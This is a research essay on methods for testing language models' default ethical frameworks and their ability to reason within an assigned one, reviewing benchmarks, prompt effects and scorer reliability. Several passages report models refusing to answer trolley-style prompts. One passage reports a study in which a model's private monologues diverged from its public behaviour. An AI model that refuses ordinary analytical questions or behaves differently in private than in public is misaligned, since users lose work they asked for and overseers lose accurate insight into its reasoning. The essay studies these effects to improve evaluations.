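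Answers to familiar cases are also harder to interpret. All five models labelled their answers to the standard lever case utilitarian, but textbook discussion of that case may have been in the training data of all five, and they could be repeating it. New cases, such as the nurse's, are less likely to have this problem.

### Prompts that already name a framework

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared moral reasoning in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. It tested the verdicts of 13 models but analysed the ethical frameworks of only one, Qwen3.5-27B. Llama-3.3-70B scored how strongly each of Qwen's explanations reflected ten frameworks. Utilitarianism had the largest share in five of the six languages, ranging from 0.38 to 0.56. In Hindi, deontology had the largest share, at 0.38, and care ethics was also prominent.

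According to the paper's appendix, the prompts told the model to use "a specific reasoning framework", such as utilitarianism, deontology, justice or common sense. This makes it hard to accept the paper's conclusion that models rely on shared frameworks across languages as a finding about defaults. The utilitarian example, printed in Hindi, casts the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics and asks which of two actions is right by the principle of the greatest overall welfare. The deontology example explains that deontology is about duties and rules, and the virtue example asks whether a character shows a certain trait according to virtue ethics.

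Three of the eight sets of questions therefore named an ethical theory, and those answers belong to the instructed run. When the scorer found utilitarianism in answers to the utilitarian task, it was partly detecting the instruction. The overall shares therefore can't show what Qwen would have done if nobody had mentioned a theory. They also weight every item equally, so they depend on how many items each task contributed.

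In Hindi, deontology led even though one task asked for utilitarian reasoning, so the prompts alone don't explain the result. It may be a real effect of language, but Qwen also did badly on the Hindi versions of these tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, its accuracy score was 0.45 on the utilitarian task and 0.13 on the deontology task, compared with 0.94 and 0.93 in English. Qwen may not have been following the Hindi instructions well, in which case its reasons would drift from the framework it was given. The scorer was also less reliable in Hindi. When an expert checked 20 explanations in each language, the average error in the framework scores was 0.14 in Hindi and 0.07 in English.

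Farid and colleagues could test the claim about defaults with the answers they already have by recalculating the shares without the tasks that name a theory. One of the remaining sets, UniMoral, has dilemmas written separately in each language, so its results would also be free of any effect of translation.

### Refusals that hide a default

Some answers contain no moral position, and how a researcher counts them can determine the result. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) reported that o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, was more utilitarian than the non-reasoning model GPT-4o. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated their test in March 2026 with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini.

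The original prompt was "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?", followed by an instruction to answer only yes or no and give the number of people who would die. Himmelreich first collected 1,000 answers per model for each dilemma. He then compared four versions of the prompt with 100 answers each. In one version he reversed the options to "No or Yes", in another he described the scenario instead of naming it, and in a third he asked "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?".

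The table gives the percentage of answers that were a clear yes.

| Case and model | Original | Options reversed | Scenario described | "Morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Lever, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Lever, o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lever, o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
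| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| Footbridge, o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o said yes in 14% of its answers and no in 17%. It refused in 21% and discussed the problem without a clear answer in 48%, so the 14% does not show a deontological default. Dropping the non-answers would also be misleading, because 14 yes answers against 17 no answers would suggest that GPT-4o was divided, yet it said yes 99 times out of 100 when asked about permissibility.

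The refusals seem to have occurred only when the prompt used the advisory question "Should I?" and named the dilemma without describing it. Himmelreich attributes them to the advisory question, which may trigger the model's safety training. That can't be the whole cause, because as he describes the four versions, the one that spelled out the scenario kept the advisory question, and GPT-4o said yes every time.

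In the footbridge case, GPT-4o never said yes, and at least 97% of its answers to each version were a clear no. Most refusals came from the reasoning models. With the original prompt, o3-mini refused 86% of the time and o3 refused 55%. When the prompt described the scenario, o3-mini stopped refusing and said yes 71% of the time, while o3's yes answers rose to 43% and its refusals fell to 30%. But fewer refusals did not always mean more utilitarian answers. When the options were reversed, o3's refusals fell from 55% to 28%, while its yes answers barely changed and its no answers rose from 40% to 66%.

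GPT-4o-mini's jump to 92% is harder to interpret. It answered that pushing was permissible but almost never that the user should do it. A person could consistently hold both views. But on the lever case, the model also answered yes when the prompt swapped the meanings of yes and no, so its yes answers may be weak evidence of its views.

The results undermine the claim that reasoning makes these models more utilitarian on the lever case, since GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, answered yes at least 88% of the time in every version. On the footbridge case, both reasoning models answered yes more often than both ordinary ones in only two versions, the one with reversed options and the one that described the scenario. Yes-or-no answers can't establish Himmelreich's conclusion that all four models share a utilitarian default on the lever case, because a deontologist can also approve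 of pulling the lever. In the thinking-mode comparison, GPT-5.5 labelled its answer utilitarian, but its explanation included the Kantian point that the one worker was not being used as a means in the same direct way. A committed act utilitarian would push the stranger, which GPT-4o never endorsed. The original prompt also included a question about how many people would die, which directs attention to what a utilitarian would count.

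Himmelreich found by accident that GPT-4o's answers changed between sessions. On 5 March, it answered yes to the original lever prompt in 30% of 1,000 responses. On 14 March, it answered yes in 14% of 100, with the same prompt, settings and model version. Sampling error would rarely produce a fall that large, and the rates were stable within each session. Pfeffer and colleagues had found 41.5% with the same version. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed a safety filter outside the model, but he can't confirm it, and he hadn't recorded the code that OpenAI returns with each response to identify its server configuration.

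### What a neutral prompt must control

Even a prompt that names no framework can favor one through the form of its question. "Should she report it?" and "Is it permissible to report it?" are different moral questions. An act utilitarian who thinks reporting would do the most good holds that the nurse must report, while other theories may permit reporting without requiring it. The tester in the nurse example could ask both questions, along with the open question "How should she respond to her colleague?", which leaves more room for answers based on care ethics or virtue ethics. If care ethics stayed near 8 answers in 100 under every form, the tester could be more confident that the figure reflects the model and not the wording.

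Testers need to present forced-choice options in both orders, since reversing "Yes or No" changed GPT-4o-mini's result on the lever case from 100% to 88%. The same precaution applies when a model chooses from a list of frameworks, where testers can shuffle the labels, and when it gives both reasons and a decision, where they can ask for either first.

Refusals need their own category. Suppose that in 40 of the tester's 100 neutral answers, the model only told the nurse to consult hospital policy. Care ethics would then appear in 8 of the 60 answers that gave a rationale, or 13%. Samway and colleagues asked again, up to ten times, when a model refused or used the wrong format. Most models needed fewer than two attempts on average, so the effect was probably small. But a model like GPT-4o makes a choice in only a minority of its answers, and the same procedure would keep only those answers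 without showing how unusual they were. Rewording the prompt and reporting how many refusals disappear would be more informative.

Testing only in English shows a model's default framework only in English. Extending the result to other languages requires prompts that are equally free of ethical theory and a scorer validated in each language. Otherwise, testers can't tell whether a difference between languages comes from the model's reasoning or from faulty translation or scoring.

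The tester should also report the date of each run, because the service behind a version name can change while the name stays the same. She should repeat the neutral run a few weeks later and record the server code each time. She should also alternate neutral and instructed prompts within each session. If she ran the neutral prompts on 5 March and the instructed ones on 14 March, a change to a safety filter between those dates could look like an effect of the instruction.

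## Testing whether a model can use another framework when told to

In the nurse example, the tester told the model only to "Answer as a care ethicist". A more detailed instruction would make success more likely but leave less for the model to work out itself. What the 92 instructed answers show therefore depends on the instruction and on what the tester counts as success.

### How much to tell the model

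The table lists five kinds of instruction. A tester can use each one alone or add it to those above it.

| Instruction | Wording for the nurse's case | What the model still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Answer as a care ethicist." | What care ethics is, and how it bears on the case |
| Definition | "Care ethics looks for the response that meets the needs of the people involved and maintains their relationships." | How it bears on the case |
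| Persona | "You are a scholar of care ethics who advises hospital staff." | The same, with a role to keep to |
| Exclusions | "Do not give total welfare, universal rules, virtues or agreements as your main reason." | A complete argument from needs and relationships |
| Worked examples | Two other dilemmas, each with a care ethicist's answer | A way of carrying the method over to a new case |

The theory part of *MoReBench* gives the model a framework's name and definition. *Consistency Is Not Validity* adds a scholar persona. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) also lists exclusions for each of five personas. Its care ethicist must put the needs of vulnerable people above abstract or distant concerns, and may not appeal to total welfare, universal rules, virtues or hypothetical contracts as primary reasons. Because the ban covers only primary reasons, the care ethicist can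 still consider that the colleague may lose her job. A ban on all talk of consequences would stop the care ethicist from describing what the colleague needs.

Even instructions of the same kind can help a model more with one framework than another. The *MoReBench* definition of utilitarianism includes a procedure (list the possible actions, estimate how each affects everyone and choose the best), while the Kantian definition explains principles and types of duty but gives no steps. Lee and colleagues' contractualist persona includes warnings against particular mistakes, such as siding with whichever person the question happens to mention. The other four personas contain no comparable warnings, so if a model did better as a contractualist, the prompt might be the reason.

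Worked examples give the model the most information, but they are also the easiest to copy. If both examples end with advice to talk to the person concerned, the model can repeat that advice to the nurse without using care ethics, so the examples should come from other settings and have different verdicts.

### Four grades of success

Suppose the tester reads four of the instructed answers about the nurse.

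One response begins, "This is a question about caring relationships," and then recommends reporting the error because future patients will be safer. It uses the vocabulary of care ethics to introduce a utilitarian reason.

Another answer correctly states that, under care ethics, we should meet the needs of those who depend on us. It concludes that the nurse should file the report, but it never mentions who depends on her or what they need.

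A better answer applies the principle to the facts. The colleague is frightened and needs support, the patient needs to know about the dose, and the nurse can help both. But the answer's advice is still to file the report at once, as in the model's neutral answer, and nothing in the discussion of needs leads to that advice.

In the last answer, the framework determines the verdict, which is that the nurse should hold off and sit with her colleague while the colleague reports the error herself, because this meets both people's needs.

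A single answer can't prove that the framework determined the verdict, since a model could reach it some other way and add suitable reasons. The tester has to vary the case, and for care ethics she can reuse the version in which the colleague is a stranger who has moved abroad. Testing contractualism requires a different case, because the contractualist and the utilitarian both want the error reported. They could disagree if the error had seriously harmed one patient, and concealing it from him would save thousands of others a few minutes' wait each. A utilitarian might find that enough saved minutes outweigh the harm to him, but a contractualist can't add together the minutes saved by different people.

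There is some evidence that the reasoning a model works from can determine its choice. In one experiment, *MoReBench* replaced three models' reasoning on 30 dilemmas with arguments by human experts. The models changed their choice 81% to 92% of the time when the expert argued for the action they had rejected, compared with 1% to 10% when the expert argued for the action they had already chosen. Because experts wrote these arguments, the experiment doesn't show that a model's own reasoning as a care ethicist would have the same influence.

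The compliance rate is the share of instructed answers that reason in the requested framework. It could be 92% if using the framework's vocabulary counted as reasoning in it, and much lower if the framework had to determine the verdict.

### Vocabulary without deliberation

In *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, Fukui (2026) tested whether models that repeat the words of an instruction also deliberate more. In each simulation, ten copies of a model held a group conversation over 16 turns while a scripted facilitator escalated the social pressure, adding sexual pressure, shaming and threats of exclusion. Each copy produced public remarks, whispers to chosen members of the group, and a private monologue that only the researcher saw. Fukui ran over 600 simulations in English and Japanese with Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-Next-80B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models received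 either no ethical instruction, a short list of rules, the same rules with reasons, or a description of the agent in terms of virtue.

Fukui measured how much of the instruction's wording reappeared in the output. Across 24 combinations of model, language and instruction, this overlap did not correlate significantly with deliberation, consistency or attention to other members as individuals (correlations ranged from −0.16 to 0.26). With so few data points, a correlation would have to reach about 0.4 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

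Private and public text also diverged, but not in the same way for every model. In Japanese, the short rules widened the gap between Llama's monologues and its public behaviour, and adding reasons narrowed it again. None of the other three models showed this pattern. The Llama runs came from the same earlier project that supplied the hypotheses, so they only weakly confirm the pattern even for Llama. According to Fukui, GPT-4o mini produced safe remarks with little sign of deliberation, and Llama was consistent mainly because it repeated formulas. The form of the instruction did not affect the measures of deliberation for either model. Fukui, a psychiatrist who works with sexual offenders, compares the two models to patients who master the language of a treatment programme without changing their behaviour.

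The evidence is less direct than this comparison suggests. The deliberation measure counts phrases such as "if ... then" and "from her perspective", which a model can also produce formulaically. The other agents can't read the "private" monologue, but it is still text that the model wrote on request, not a record of its computation. Most of the instructions were rules of conduct rather than ethical frameworks. Even so, the results are a reason not to count the words "relationships" and "needs" as success.

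### How well models apply five frameworks

The theory part of *MoReBench* comes closer to measuring whether a model can apply a principle to the facts. It has 150 dilemmas, 30 for each framework. For each dilemma, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria and weighted them from −3 for a critical flaw to +3 for a critical strength. A second expert revised them, and the research team reviewed the result. For the nurse's case, a contractualist criterion might be that the answer compares the patient's strongest objection with the colleague's. An answer scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it does the reverse.

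The 14 models came from the GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. All are reasoning models from 2025, so current models may do better. The table shows their mean scores for the reasoning they produced before answering and for their final answers.

| Framework | Reasoning before the answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Act utilitarianism | 64.8 | 76.0 |
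| Contractualism | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| Virtue ethics | 58.0 | 73.5 |
| Contractarianism | 56.7 | 68.8 |

In the paper's main results, which use the reasoning scores, models did significantly better at Kantian and utilitarian reasoning than at virtue ethics and contractarianism. The final answers are better evidence of capability, though, because the reasoning text for closed models is usually only a summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9 for virtue ethics in its summarised reasoning and 74.6 in its final answer, presumably because the summary left out most of the argument. Virtue ethics trails utilitarianism by 6.8 points in the reasoning scores and by 2.5 in the final answers.

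Some of the remaining difference may not reflect skill. Each framework had its own dilemmas and criteria, and those for virtue ethics may have been harder. The statistical test allowed for some models being better overall, but not for some frameworks having harder tests. The Kantian definition is also broad, covering respect for other people, obedience to the law, good character and the happiness of others, among other things. An ordinary answer would mention several of these without reasoning like Kant. Scoring neutral answers against the same criteria would show how much of the 77.4 came from the instruction.

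A score of 58 also doesn't mean that a model failed. In the general part of *MoReBench*, which uses criteria meant to be neutral between theories, two groups of human experts wrote high-quality arguments about 30 dilemmas. They averaged 53 and 55, while the models' final answers averaged 72. The models didn't necessarily reason better, because the experts wrote only about 500 words each and longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion.

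Given these scores, inability is a poor explanation for why models rarely use virtue ethics or contractualism by default. Unequal skill could still contribute in particular models. Claude Opus 4.1's final answers scored 73.2 for Kantian deontology and 55.6 for contractarianism, while GPT-5's scored 81.3 and 78.3. If neither model used contractarianism unprompted, lack of skill would be a more plausible reason for Claude than for GPT-5. However, Claude's answers were only about two-thirds as long as GPT-5's, which may explain some of the difference. *MoReBench* also leaves out care ethics, so its scores can't show whether skill explains the 8 neutral answers about the nurse.

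### When harm avoidance overrides the instruction

A model that can argue within a framework may still not follow it when choosing what to do. *CORDA* tests this choice by giving models a ranked list of moral rules and telling them to follow it strictly. Its utilitarian list starts with minimising harm to humans, then to animals, then to robots. The model only has to compare how many would be harmed, so it doesn't need to know what utilitarianism is.

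Ten small and medium-sized models received this list with four dilemmas in which sacrificing one person saves five. Switch and Push are the lever and footbridge cases. In Lifeboat, saving the five means throwing someone out of an overcrowded boat, and in Transplant it means killing a healthy patient for his organs.

In Switch, all ten models pulled the lever in more than 90% of runs. In Push, nine of the ten did nothing in more than half of runs, although the instruction required them to push. Compliance fell sharply in Lifeboat and Transplant, and most models let the five patients die.

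The numbers are the same in all four cases, so arithmetic can't explain the models' difficulty on the last three. *CORDA* suggests that safety training taught them to avoid outputs associated with harm and that this habit outweighs the instruction. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't compare models with and without such training. The high figure for Switch is weak evidence that models follow the instruction, because most models pull the lever without it.

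Transplant is therefore a bad test of capability. A model that refuses to kill the healthy patient may still be able to work out what a utilitarian would recommend. A question such as "What would a committed act utilitarian say here?" would test that ability without asking the model to endorse the killing. The *CORDA* prompt instead tests whether an instruction can make the model choose as a utilitarian would, which is closer to steerability (how far an instruction moves a model from its default).

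Across all 90 dilemmas and four ranked lists, the models chose the action the list required without instruction in 24% to 28% of cases. They switched to it when instructed in 47% to 60%, and chose a different action both times in 14% to 27%. So when a model's default conflicted with the instruction, the model usually followed the instruction. However, the average score for following the lists rose by only 0.013 to 0.050 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hard to reconcile with that many switches.

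Not every failure involved harm avoidance. In one dilemma about a high-rise fire, Command-R 7B had to choose between a maintenance worker and four prototype robots. Its rules put humans first, but it chose to push the worker off a ledge. It explained that the surviving robots could help rescue people in future, which would minimise harm to humans. The model cited the right principle but misapplied it, so a scorer that only checked for the principle would have counted the answer as a success.

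*CORDA* also counts a refusal as choosing whatever happens if nobody acts. This matters little for nine of the models, which refused less than 2.6% of prompts. But gpt-oss-20b refused 19%, so some of its apparent failures to follow instructions were refusals to answer. The models had at most 26 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and larger ones may follow the lists more closely.

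### Personas that forbid rival reasons

Explicit exclusions might make a model less likely to fall back on its default framework, because they rule out its usual reasons. Lee and colleagues used their five personas to find dilemmas on which the frameworks disagree. One model, GPT-4.1-mini, answered 657 dilemmas as each persona, and every dilemma came in two versions.

In one of their examples, a driver has hit a deer, which lies injured in the road. In the first version, a friend will put it down only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will do so unless the driver stops him. Someone who wants the deer put down should answer yes to "Will you have him do it?" and no to "Will you stop him?". Someone who answers no to both shows omission bias, a preference for not intervening whatever the outcome. A tester could also write two versions of the nurse case. In one, the report is still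 a blank form, and in the other, it will go out at midnight unless she cancels it.

In 218 of the 657 dilemmas, at least two personas consistently preferred opposite outcomes. The utilitarian and the deontologist disagreed this way in 166 dilemmas, but the virtue ethicist and the contractualist in only 12. This is some of the best evidence here that an instruction can change a model's verdict as well as its vocabulary. GPT-4.1-mini answered each version only once per persona, so some of the disagreements could be noise.

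It's mostly unclear whether omission bias survives the exclusions, because Lee and colleagues don't report how often it occurred in the personas' answers. It didn't disappear completely. In one dilemma, every persona answered either yes to both versions or no to both, and the personas didn't all agree, so at least one must have answered no twice.

The main results come from eight other models, which answered the 218 selected dilemmas without any persona. They answered no to both versions 30% of the time on average, ranging from 6% to 55%. The average was about 17% for random samples from all 657 dilemmas, so the bias was stronger where the frameworks disagreed.

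Lee and colleagues also asked the eight models to state a general moral principle and then apply it. This is a weaker test than assigning a framework, since the model chooses its own principle, but it tests whether a stated principle controls the answer. Average omission bias fell to 21%. Asking the models to think step by step lowered it further, to 14%. Some of the improvement was only apparent, because the rate at which models answered yes to both versions also rose, from 6% to 11% with the stated principle and to 14% with step-by-step thinking. In Llama 3.1 8B, stating a principle first raised omission bias from 49% to 90%. Evidently, a model can state a principle and then give answers that no consistent use of it would support.

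Researchers could test what the exclusions contribute by running the eight models on the same dilemmas with no persona, with a persona, and with a persona plus exclusions. If a model still refused to intervene under both persona prompts, forbidding rival reasons would have changed its justifications but not its choices.

### Failures that come from the format

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) show how much a test's format can hide. For *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, they took arguments from encyclopedia articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. They gave a model either the premises or the conclusion of an argument and asked it to supply the other. A second language model compared the first model's claims with a reference answer.

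The score, called F1, combines two measures:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, *P*, is the share of the model's claims that match the reference answer. Recall, *R*, is the share of the reference answer's claims that the model's answer includes. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, which looks poor given a maximum of 1.

The researchers then read Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning and found that it was attempting the task, not refusing. It lost points partly because of a common habit among the models, which often listed several conclusions when the reference answer had one. If one of four conclusions is right, recall is 1 but precision is 0.25, so the score is 0.4. A model could also score 0 for splitting "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two correct claims, because the scorer matched neither half to the whole.

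Follow-up experiments used five models, only some of which were among the original twelve. When the prompt stated how many premises the argument had, Claude Opus 4.5's score for recovering premises rose from 0.510 to 0.662. In each model's best format, overall scores were between 0.65 and 0.68, but Kierans and colleagues chose these formats after seeing the results, so the scores partly reflect luck. Using a single improved format for all five models raised their average from 0.51 to 0.58, which is a fairer estimate of how much the original format had lowered scores.

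No format suited every model. Asking for only the most likely conclusion raised GPT-5.1's score on those questions to 0.667 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 0.200. A tester who used only that format would have concluded that Gemini could barely follow a moral argument. Naming the theory and defining its concepts made little difference once the model had the relevant paragraph. More instruction doesn't help if the model already knows the theory and is losing points for some other reason.

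The benchmark is preliminary. A single language model generated the reference arguments, and one person reviewed them. The scorer agreed only moderately with human grading. No human experts have taken the test, so nobody knows what a good score would be.

### Successes that come from memory or vocabulary

The same experiments show how a test can overstate capability. When Kierans and colleagues removed the source text and left only the premises, most scores stayed about the same or improved. GPT-5.1's score rose from 0.544 to 0.679 in one condition. The researchers infer that the models had already learned these standard arguments in training. Recalling a standard argument doesn't show that a model could construct a new one about the nurse.

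In an instructed test, as in a neutral one, a model can answer a famous dilemma from memory by recalling that utilitarians are supposed to push the stranger off the footbridge. The tester learns more by changing the case so that the textbook answer is wrong. For example, if the trolley is certain to stop before it reaches the five people, a utilitarian has no reason to push anyone.

Naming a framework also encourages the model to use that framework's keywords, which can inflate the score. To estimate by how much, the tester could use a control prompt that asks the model to mention relationships, needs and dependence but doesn't ask for care ethics. If the control answers scored as well as the instructed ones, the score would be measuring vocabulary.

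### A fair instructed test

To compare a model's skill in all five frameworks, a tester should use the same dilemmas for each, which *MoReBench* did not do. The dilemmas should be new, and the frameworks should disagree about at least some of them. Each dilemma also needs two variants, one that changes a relevant fact and one that changes an irrelevant detail. The stakes should be low enough that refusals and harm avoidance don't dominate the results, which makes the nurse's case a better choice than Transplant.

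The prompts should give every framework a similar amount of help. Specialists in each framework could write its definition, with every definition having the same length and the same number of steps and warnings. The tester should try several formats on practice dilemmas, choose one before the real test and report how much the others changed the results. To see how much help the model needs, the tester could run the test with only the framework's name, then add the definition, the persona and the exclusions in turn. A model that succeeds with only the name knows more about the framework than one that needs a page of guidance.

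Scorers should grade each answer against the criteria for the other frameworks as well as the one the model was told to use. If an answer written from a care ethics perspective did equally well on the utilitarian criteria, the criteria would be measuring good general reasoning rather than care ethics. The tester has to count refusals separately, as in the neutral run, and check whether a low score comes from the model or the scorer.

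Finally, the tester should report each grade of success separately. Suppose that all 92 successful answers about the nurse used the vocabulary of care ethics, 88 also stated its principle correctly, 75 applied the principle to the people in the story, and 40 changed their advice when the colleague became a stranger. She could say that the model can usually apply care ethics when asked, but that its advice depends on care ethics less than half the time.

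## How scorers detect a framework and where they err

In the tester's two runs, a scorer found care ethics in 92 instructed answers and 8 neutral ones, but the numbers of answers that used it could be different. If the scorer easily recognized care ethics in instructed answers but often overlooked it in neutral ones, scoring errors would account for part of the gap.

### Word lists, classifiers, language models and people

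The simplest scorer is a program that counts words associated with each framework. Anyone can check which words led to a label, but the program misses frameworks in text that avoids the usual vocabulary. It also can't distinguish "her relationship with the patient matters most" from "her relationship with the patient is beside the point".

A trained classifier learns from texts that people have labelled. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) found that such classifiers were much better than large general-purpose models at detecting moral foundations, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The large models missed a lot of moral content, and rewording their instructions helped little and sometimes made them worse. But a classifier for care ethics would need many labelled examples, which someone would have to produce first.

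Most studies of ethical frameworks use a language model as the scorer and put the definitions in its prompt. Samway and colleagues checked their scorer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, against their own manual labels. Its recall, or sensitivity, was 0.859, so it found about 86% of the rationales they had marked. Its precision was 0.845, so about 15% of the labels it assigned were wrong. The precision figure doesn't give the specificity, which depends on how often Gemini flagged a rationale in answers that lacked it.

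The check of the scorer, Gemini, covered answers from only two models, and all of those answers gave reasons before the decision. Samway and colleagues then used Gemini to score many other models, as well as reasons given after the decision. If Gemini was less accurate when the reasons came second, that could explain some of the difference they found between the two orders.

Human annotators are the usual standard for judging the other scorers, but they also make mistakes. In *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), language models flagged moral content that annotators had missed, and an independent expert agreed with the models in most of the cases reviewed. But the expert reviewed only posts in which the models had found much more moral content than the annotators had, so the review couldn't measure how often models miss content that annotators catch.

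People also disagree with one another about moral reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to judge 500 short cases. For some cases, the annotators also explained their verdicts by choosing from ten principles, such as harm, honesty and respect. They agreed on 88% of verdicts but much less on principles. Overlap between two people is the number of principles both chose divided by the number either chose. If one person picks harm and respect and another picks harm and honesty, the overlap is about 0.33. The average was 0.42 for everyday wrongs and 0.27 for cases about duties and excuses.

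These annotators were explaining their own verdicts, which is a different task from labelling someone else's reasoning. Still, the low overlap suggests that testers should be wary of treating one person's labels as correct.

### One label, several labels or 100 points

Suppose the model gives this neutral answer about the nurse: "Report it today, because the next patient may not be so lucky. But go with your colleague. She's terrified and shouldn't have to face this alone." A scorer that must choose one label would probably choose utilitarianism. A scorer that can choose several might add care ethics, and one that divides 100 points might give utilitarianism 55 and care ethics 45. So the number of neutral answers counted as using care ethics depends partly on the label format.

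Huang and colleagues divided 100 points among the *MoReBench* frameworks, then scored the same answers on a second list that included care ethics, giving each framework its own score out of 100. Care ethics averaged between 44 and 62 for every model at every step but never had the highest average. A tester who recorded only the leading framework could conclude that these models hardly use care ethics, although the scorer found a fair amount of it in their answers.

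The definitions in the scorer's prompt also affect which framework it reports. In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini assign a single label to the last step of 1,799 answers by six OpenAI models. Contractualism was the most common label, at 35.5%, just ahead of deontology. But the prompt defined contractualism as prioritizing "relationships, empathy, and protection of vulnerable individuals", which is much closer to care ethics than to Scanlon's theory. Someone who read only the labels would think the models had a contractualist default. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and used more exact definitions in their main analysis.

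The pilot scorer labelled each text three times, and all three labels matched in at least 95% of cases. Repetition can reveal an erratic scorer but not a bad definition, which the scorer would apply consistently.

### Following the framework from step to step

In the main study, GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each answered about 1,200 questions in four steps. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, divided 100 points among the five frameworks at every step. Huang and colleagues call the resulting sequence a moral reasoning trajectory. In one of their examples, someone asks for help picking up the towels on the bathroom floor, and the excuse is that there aren't any towels there. GPT-5 considered whether this excuse was reasonable, and its four steps received these points:

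| Step | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics | Contractualism | Contractarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the issue | 35 | 20 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| 2. Consider intentions and context | 25 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 3. Evaluate from multiple perspectives | 20 | 15 | 20 | 35 | 10 |
| 4. Reach a judgment | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 |

The leading framework can change at every step, for example from deontology to utilitarianism to contractualism and back to deontology. Across the three models, it changed from one step to the next in 55.4% to 57.7% of cases. It stayed the same throughout only 16.4% to 17.8% of trajectories.

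Many of the leads were narrow. The leading framework averaged 36 points, compared with the 20 each framework would get in an even split, and it received more than half the points in only 8% of steps. In the towel example, the scores at the second and fourth steps differ only by a shift of 5 points from utilitarianism to deontology, but that is enough to change the label.

Some of the switching may therefore come from the scorer. In another example, about a refusal to fetch chocolate because it is the wrong brand, the scorer gave all five frameworks 20 points each at the second step. Contractualism led at the first and third steps, so the trajectory switched either once or three times, depending on the tie-breaking rule. The four steps also cover different topics, and a step about intentions can lead the model to discuss character. Scoring each step twice would show how often the leading framework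 changes even though the text is the same.

Two results, however, suggest that the scorer was responding to the text rather than choosing at random, and that much of the mixing in the neutral answers was real. When Huang and colleagues told the models to use only one framework (utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics), the leading framework changed from one step to the next only 6% to 11% of the time. In the neutral run, answers to questions about duties most often ended in deontology, and answers to questions about character in virtue ethics.

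A model that switches this often has no obvious single default framework. On average, Qwen's first step leaned towards deontology, its second towards virtue ethics and its last two towards utilitarianism, so a researcher could give it any of the three labels by choosing which step to score. GPT-5 leaned towards deontology at every step except the third.

Discarding the mixed answers would make a model's default look much firmer than it is. Deontology led in 67% of the GPT-5 trajectories that had the same leading framework throughout, but those trajectories made up less than a fifth of GPT-5's answers. Reporting each framework's average share and how often the leading framework changed would describe these models better than a single label.

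### What a similarity of 0.859 means

Three graduate assistants with some training in ethics checked the scorer by dividing the points themselves. Each scored 30 steps, including 20 that all three scored, so together they covered 50 of the 14,384 steps. The steps came from neutral answers, the right kind of text for studying a default. The average cosine similarity between the human and model splits was 0.859.

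Cosine similarity treats each split as an arrow and measures how closely the two arrows point in the same direction:

$$\cos(h,m) = \frac{\sum_i h_i m_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}}$$

Here $h_i$ and $m_i$ are the points that the person and the model gave to framework $i$. The result is 1 if the proportions are identical and 0 if the two scorers gave points to entirely different frameworks.

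Fairly even splits resemble one another whatever the text contains, so a similarity of 0.859 doesn't mean the scorer was right 86% of the time. A scorer that gave every framework 20 points without reading the text would have a similarity of 0.90 with the first step of the towel example. The human splits may have been more lopsided than that, and such a scorer would then do worse. Without its average on the same 50 steps, we can't tell how much of the 0.859 reflects skill.

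Two splits can also be very similar and still have different leading frameworks. In the towel example, the splits at the second and fourth steps have a similarity of 0.99, but one is labelled utilitarian and the other deontological. The switching rates depend entirely on which framework leads, so a more useful check would be how often the person and the model chose the same leading framework. Huang and colleagues could calculate this from their existing annotations.

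The people and the model also judged whether a change of framework between two steps was logically justified, and they gave nearly opposite answers. The people accepted 94.4% of the changes, which Huang and colleagues cite in support of their method. The model's average score was between 0.185 and 0.191 out of 1. Almost all of that came from trajectories with no changes, which automatically scored 1, so the model must have rejected nearly every change. The people may have been too lenient, or the model too strict. Either way, a good result on dividing points doesn't show that a scorer is reliable at related tasks.

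### Two unknowns in the detection rate

Suppose the tester now instructs the model to answer as a contractualist, and the scorer finds contractualism in 60 of the 100 answers. In the other 40, the model may have failed to follow the instruction, or the scorer may have missed contractualist reasoning that was there.

Let *c* be the compliance rate, Se the scorer's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The scorer correctly flags a share Se of the answers that comply. It wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of those that don't. The detection rate, *d*, is the sum of the two groups:

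$$d = c\cdot Se + (1-c)(1-Sp)$$

If the specificity is 0.97, the scorer wrongly flags 3% of the answers that aren't contractualist. A detection rate of 0.60 could then come from a model that always complies and a scorer that detects only 60% of contractualist answers, since the second term is zero when *c* is 1. It could also come from a model that complies 59% of the time and a scorer with perfect sensitivity, because 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.03 is about 0.60. Many combinations in between also fit, such as a compliance rate of 75% and a sensitivity of 0.79, so the detection rate alone isn't enough to determine how often the model complies.

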